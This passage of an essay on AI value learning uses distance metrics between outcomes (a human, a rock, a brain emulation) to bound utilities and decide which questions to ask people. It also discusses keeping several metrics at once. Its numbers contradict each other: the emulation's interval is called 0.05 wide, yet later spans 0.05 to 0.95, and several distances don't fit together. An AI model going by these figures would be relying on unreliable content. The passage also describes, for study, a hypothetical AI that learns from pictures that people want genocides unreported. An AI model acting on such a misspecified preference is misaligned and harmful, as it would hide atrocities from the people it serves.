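If the modeller can't infer the utility of the emulation, they can ask people. Suppose people agree on 0.6. This contradicts both metrics at a constant of 1, since neither interval contains 0.6. The modeller could keep the physical metric by raising the constant to 6, or the functional metric by raising it to 4, but either change would widen every other interval. The direct answer therefore takes precedence over the metric for that outcome, and shows that the combination of metric and constant was wrong.

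The modeller can't ask about every outcome, so the metric still determines how each answer extends to its neighbours. It may also influence which outcomes the modeller asks about, since a natural policy is to ask where the interval is widest. For an unfamiliar animal at distance 0.8 from both the human and the rock, the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8. The emulation's interval is 0.05 wide under either metric, so the modeller would ask about the animal first and might never ask about the emulation.

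People also need to know what they are judging. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in a remote country that the pictures don't show, so people rank it as highly as an otherwise identical world without the genocide. If they give low ranks only to worlds with pictures of mass graves, the AI may learn that they want genocides to go unreported. The AI would already have to know that the killings matter in order to choose pictures that show them.

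Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve this, because they can't predict all the consequences. Some actions may not fit into their picture of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have for people a thousand years ago. Sometimes people also have no settled preference to report, which Armstrong distinguishes from having one that the AI doesn't yet know. In those cases, asking more questions may only produce answers that depend on how the questions are worded.

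### Keeping several metrics

A modeller who can't decide between the physical and functional metrics could keep both and let the agent act only where they agree. The emulation is worth at least 0.05 more than the rock and at least 0.05 less than the human under both metrics, so the agent could replace a rock with an emulation but not a human with one.

The two metrics disagree about most of the harder choices. Suppose the agent must choose between an emulation for certain and a gamble that gives a human life with probability $p$ and a rock otherwise, so that the gamble's expected utility is $p$. Under both metrics, the emulation is better if $p$ is below 0.05 and the gamble is better if $p$ is above 0.95. If $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9, the gamble is better under the physical metric and the emulation is better under the functional metric, so the agent has no instruction in the cases people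 are most likely to argue about.

Doing nothing in those cases isn't neutral either, because the result depends on what happens by default, as with the impact measures. If the emulation is already running, an agent that doesn't act keeps it and gives up the chance of a human life. If the gamble is already under way, the agent lets it continue, and the emulation never exists.

Using both metrics also amounts to using a third, which takes the larger of their two distances for each pair of outcomes. Under this metric, the emulation is 0.95 from both the rock and the human. With a constant of 1, its utility then lies between 0.05 and 0.95, which is exactly the range the two metrics cover between them. Taking the smaller distances would put the emulation 0.1 from both. This isn't a metric, because going from rock to human through the emulation would be shorter than going directly. No utility would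 fit these distances either, since the emulation would have to be worth at most 0.1 and at least 0.9.

The modeller also has to decide which metrics to include. A person who is sure that no computer has an inner life might propose a pseudometric that puts the emulation at distance zero from the rock, which makes the emulation's utility exactly zero. If the modeller includes it, the agent can no longer prefer the emulation even to a gamble with a 2% chance of a human life. If the modeller leaves it out, they treat that person's view as not worth considering. Adding metrics makes the agent less likely to do something terrible by some reasonable standard, but it also permits the agent fewer actions.

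I think several metrics together are more useful for choosing questions than for choosing actions. A modeller who compares the two intervals for the emulation will notice that neither contains any value between 0.1 and 0.9, and can ask people about the emulation before the agent has to act. With only one metric, the modeller would have a narrow interval and no reason to ask.
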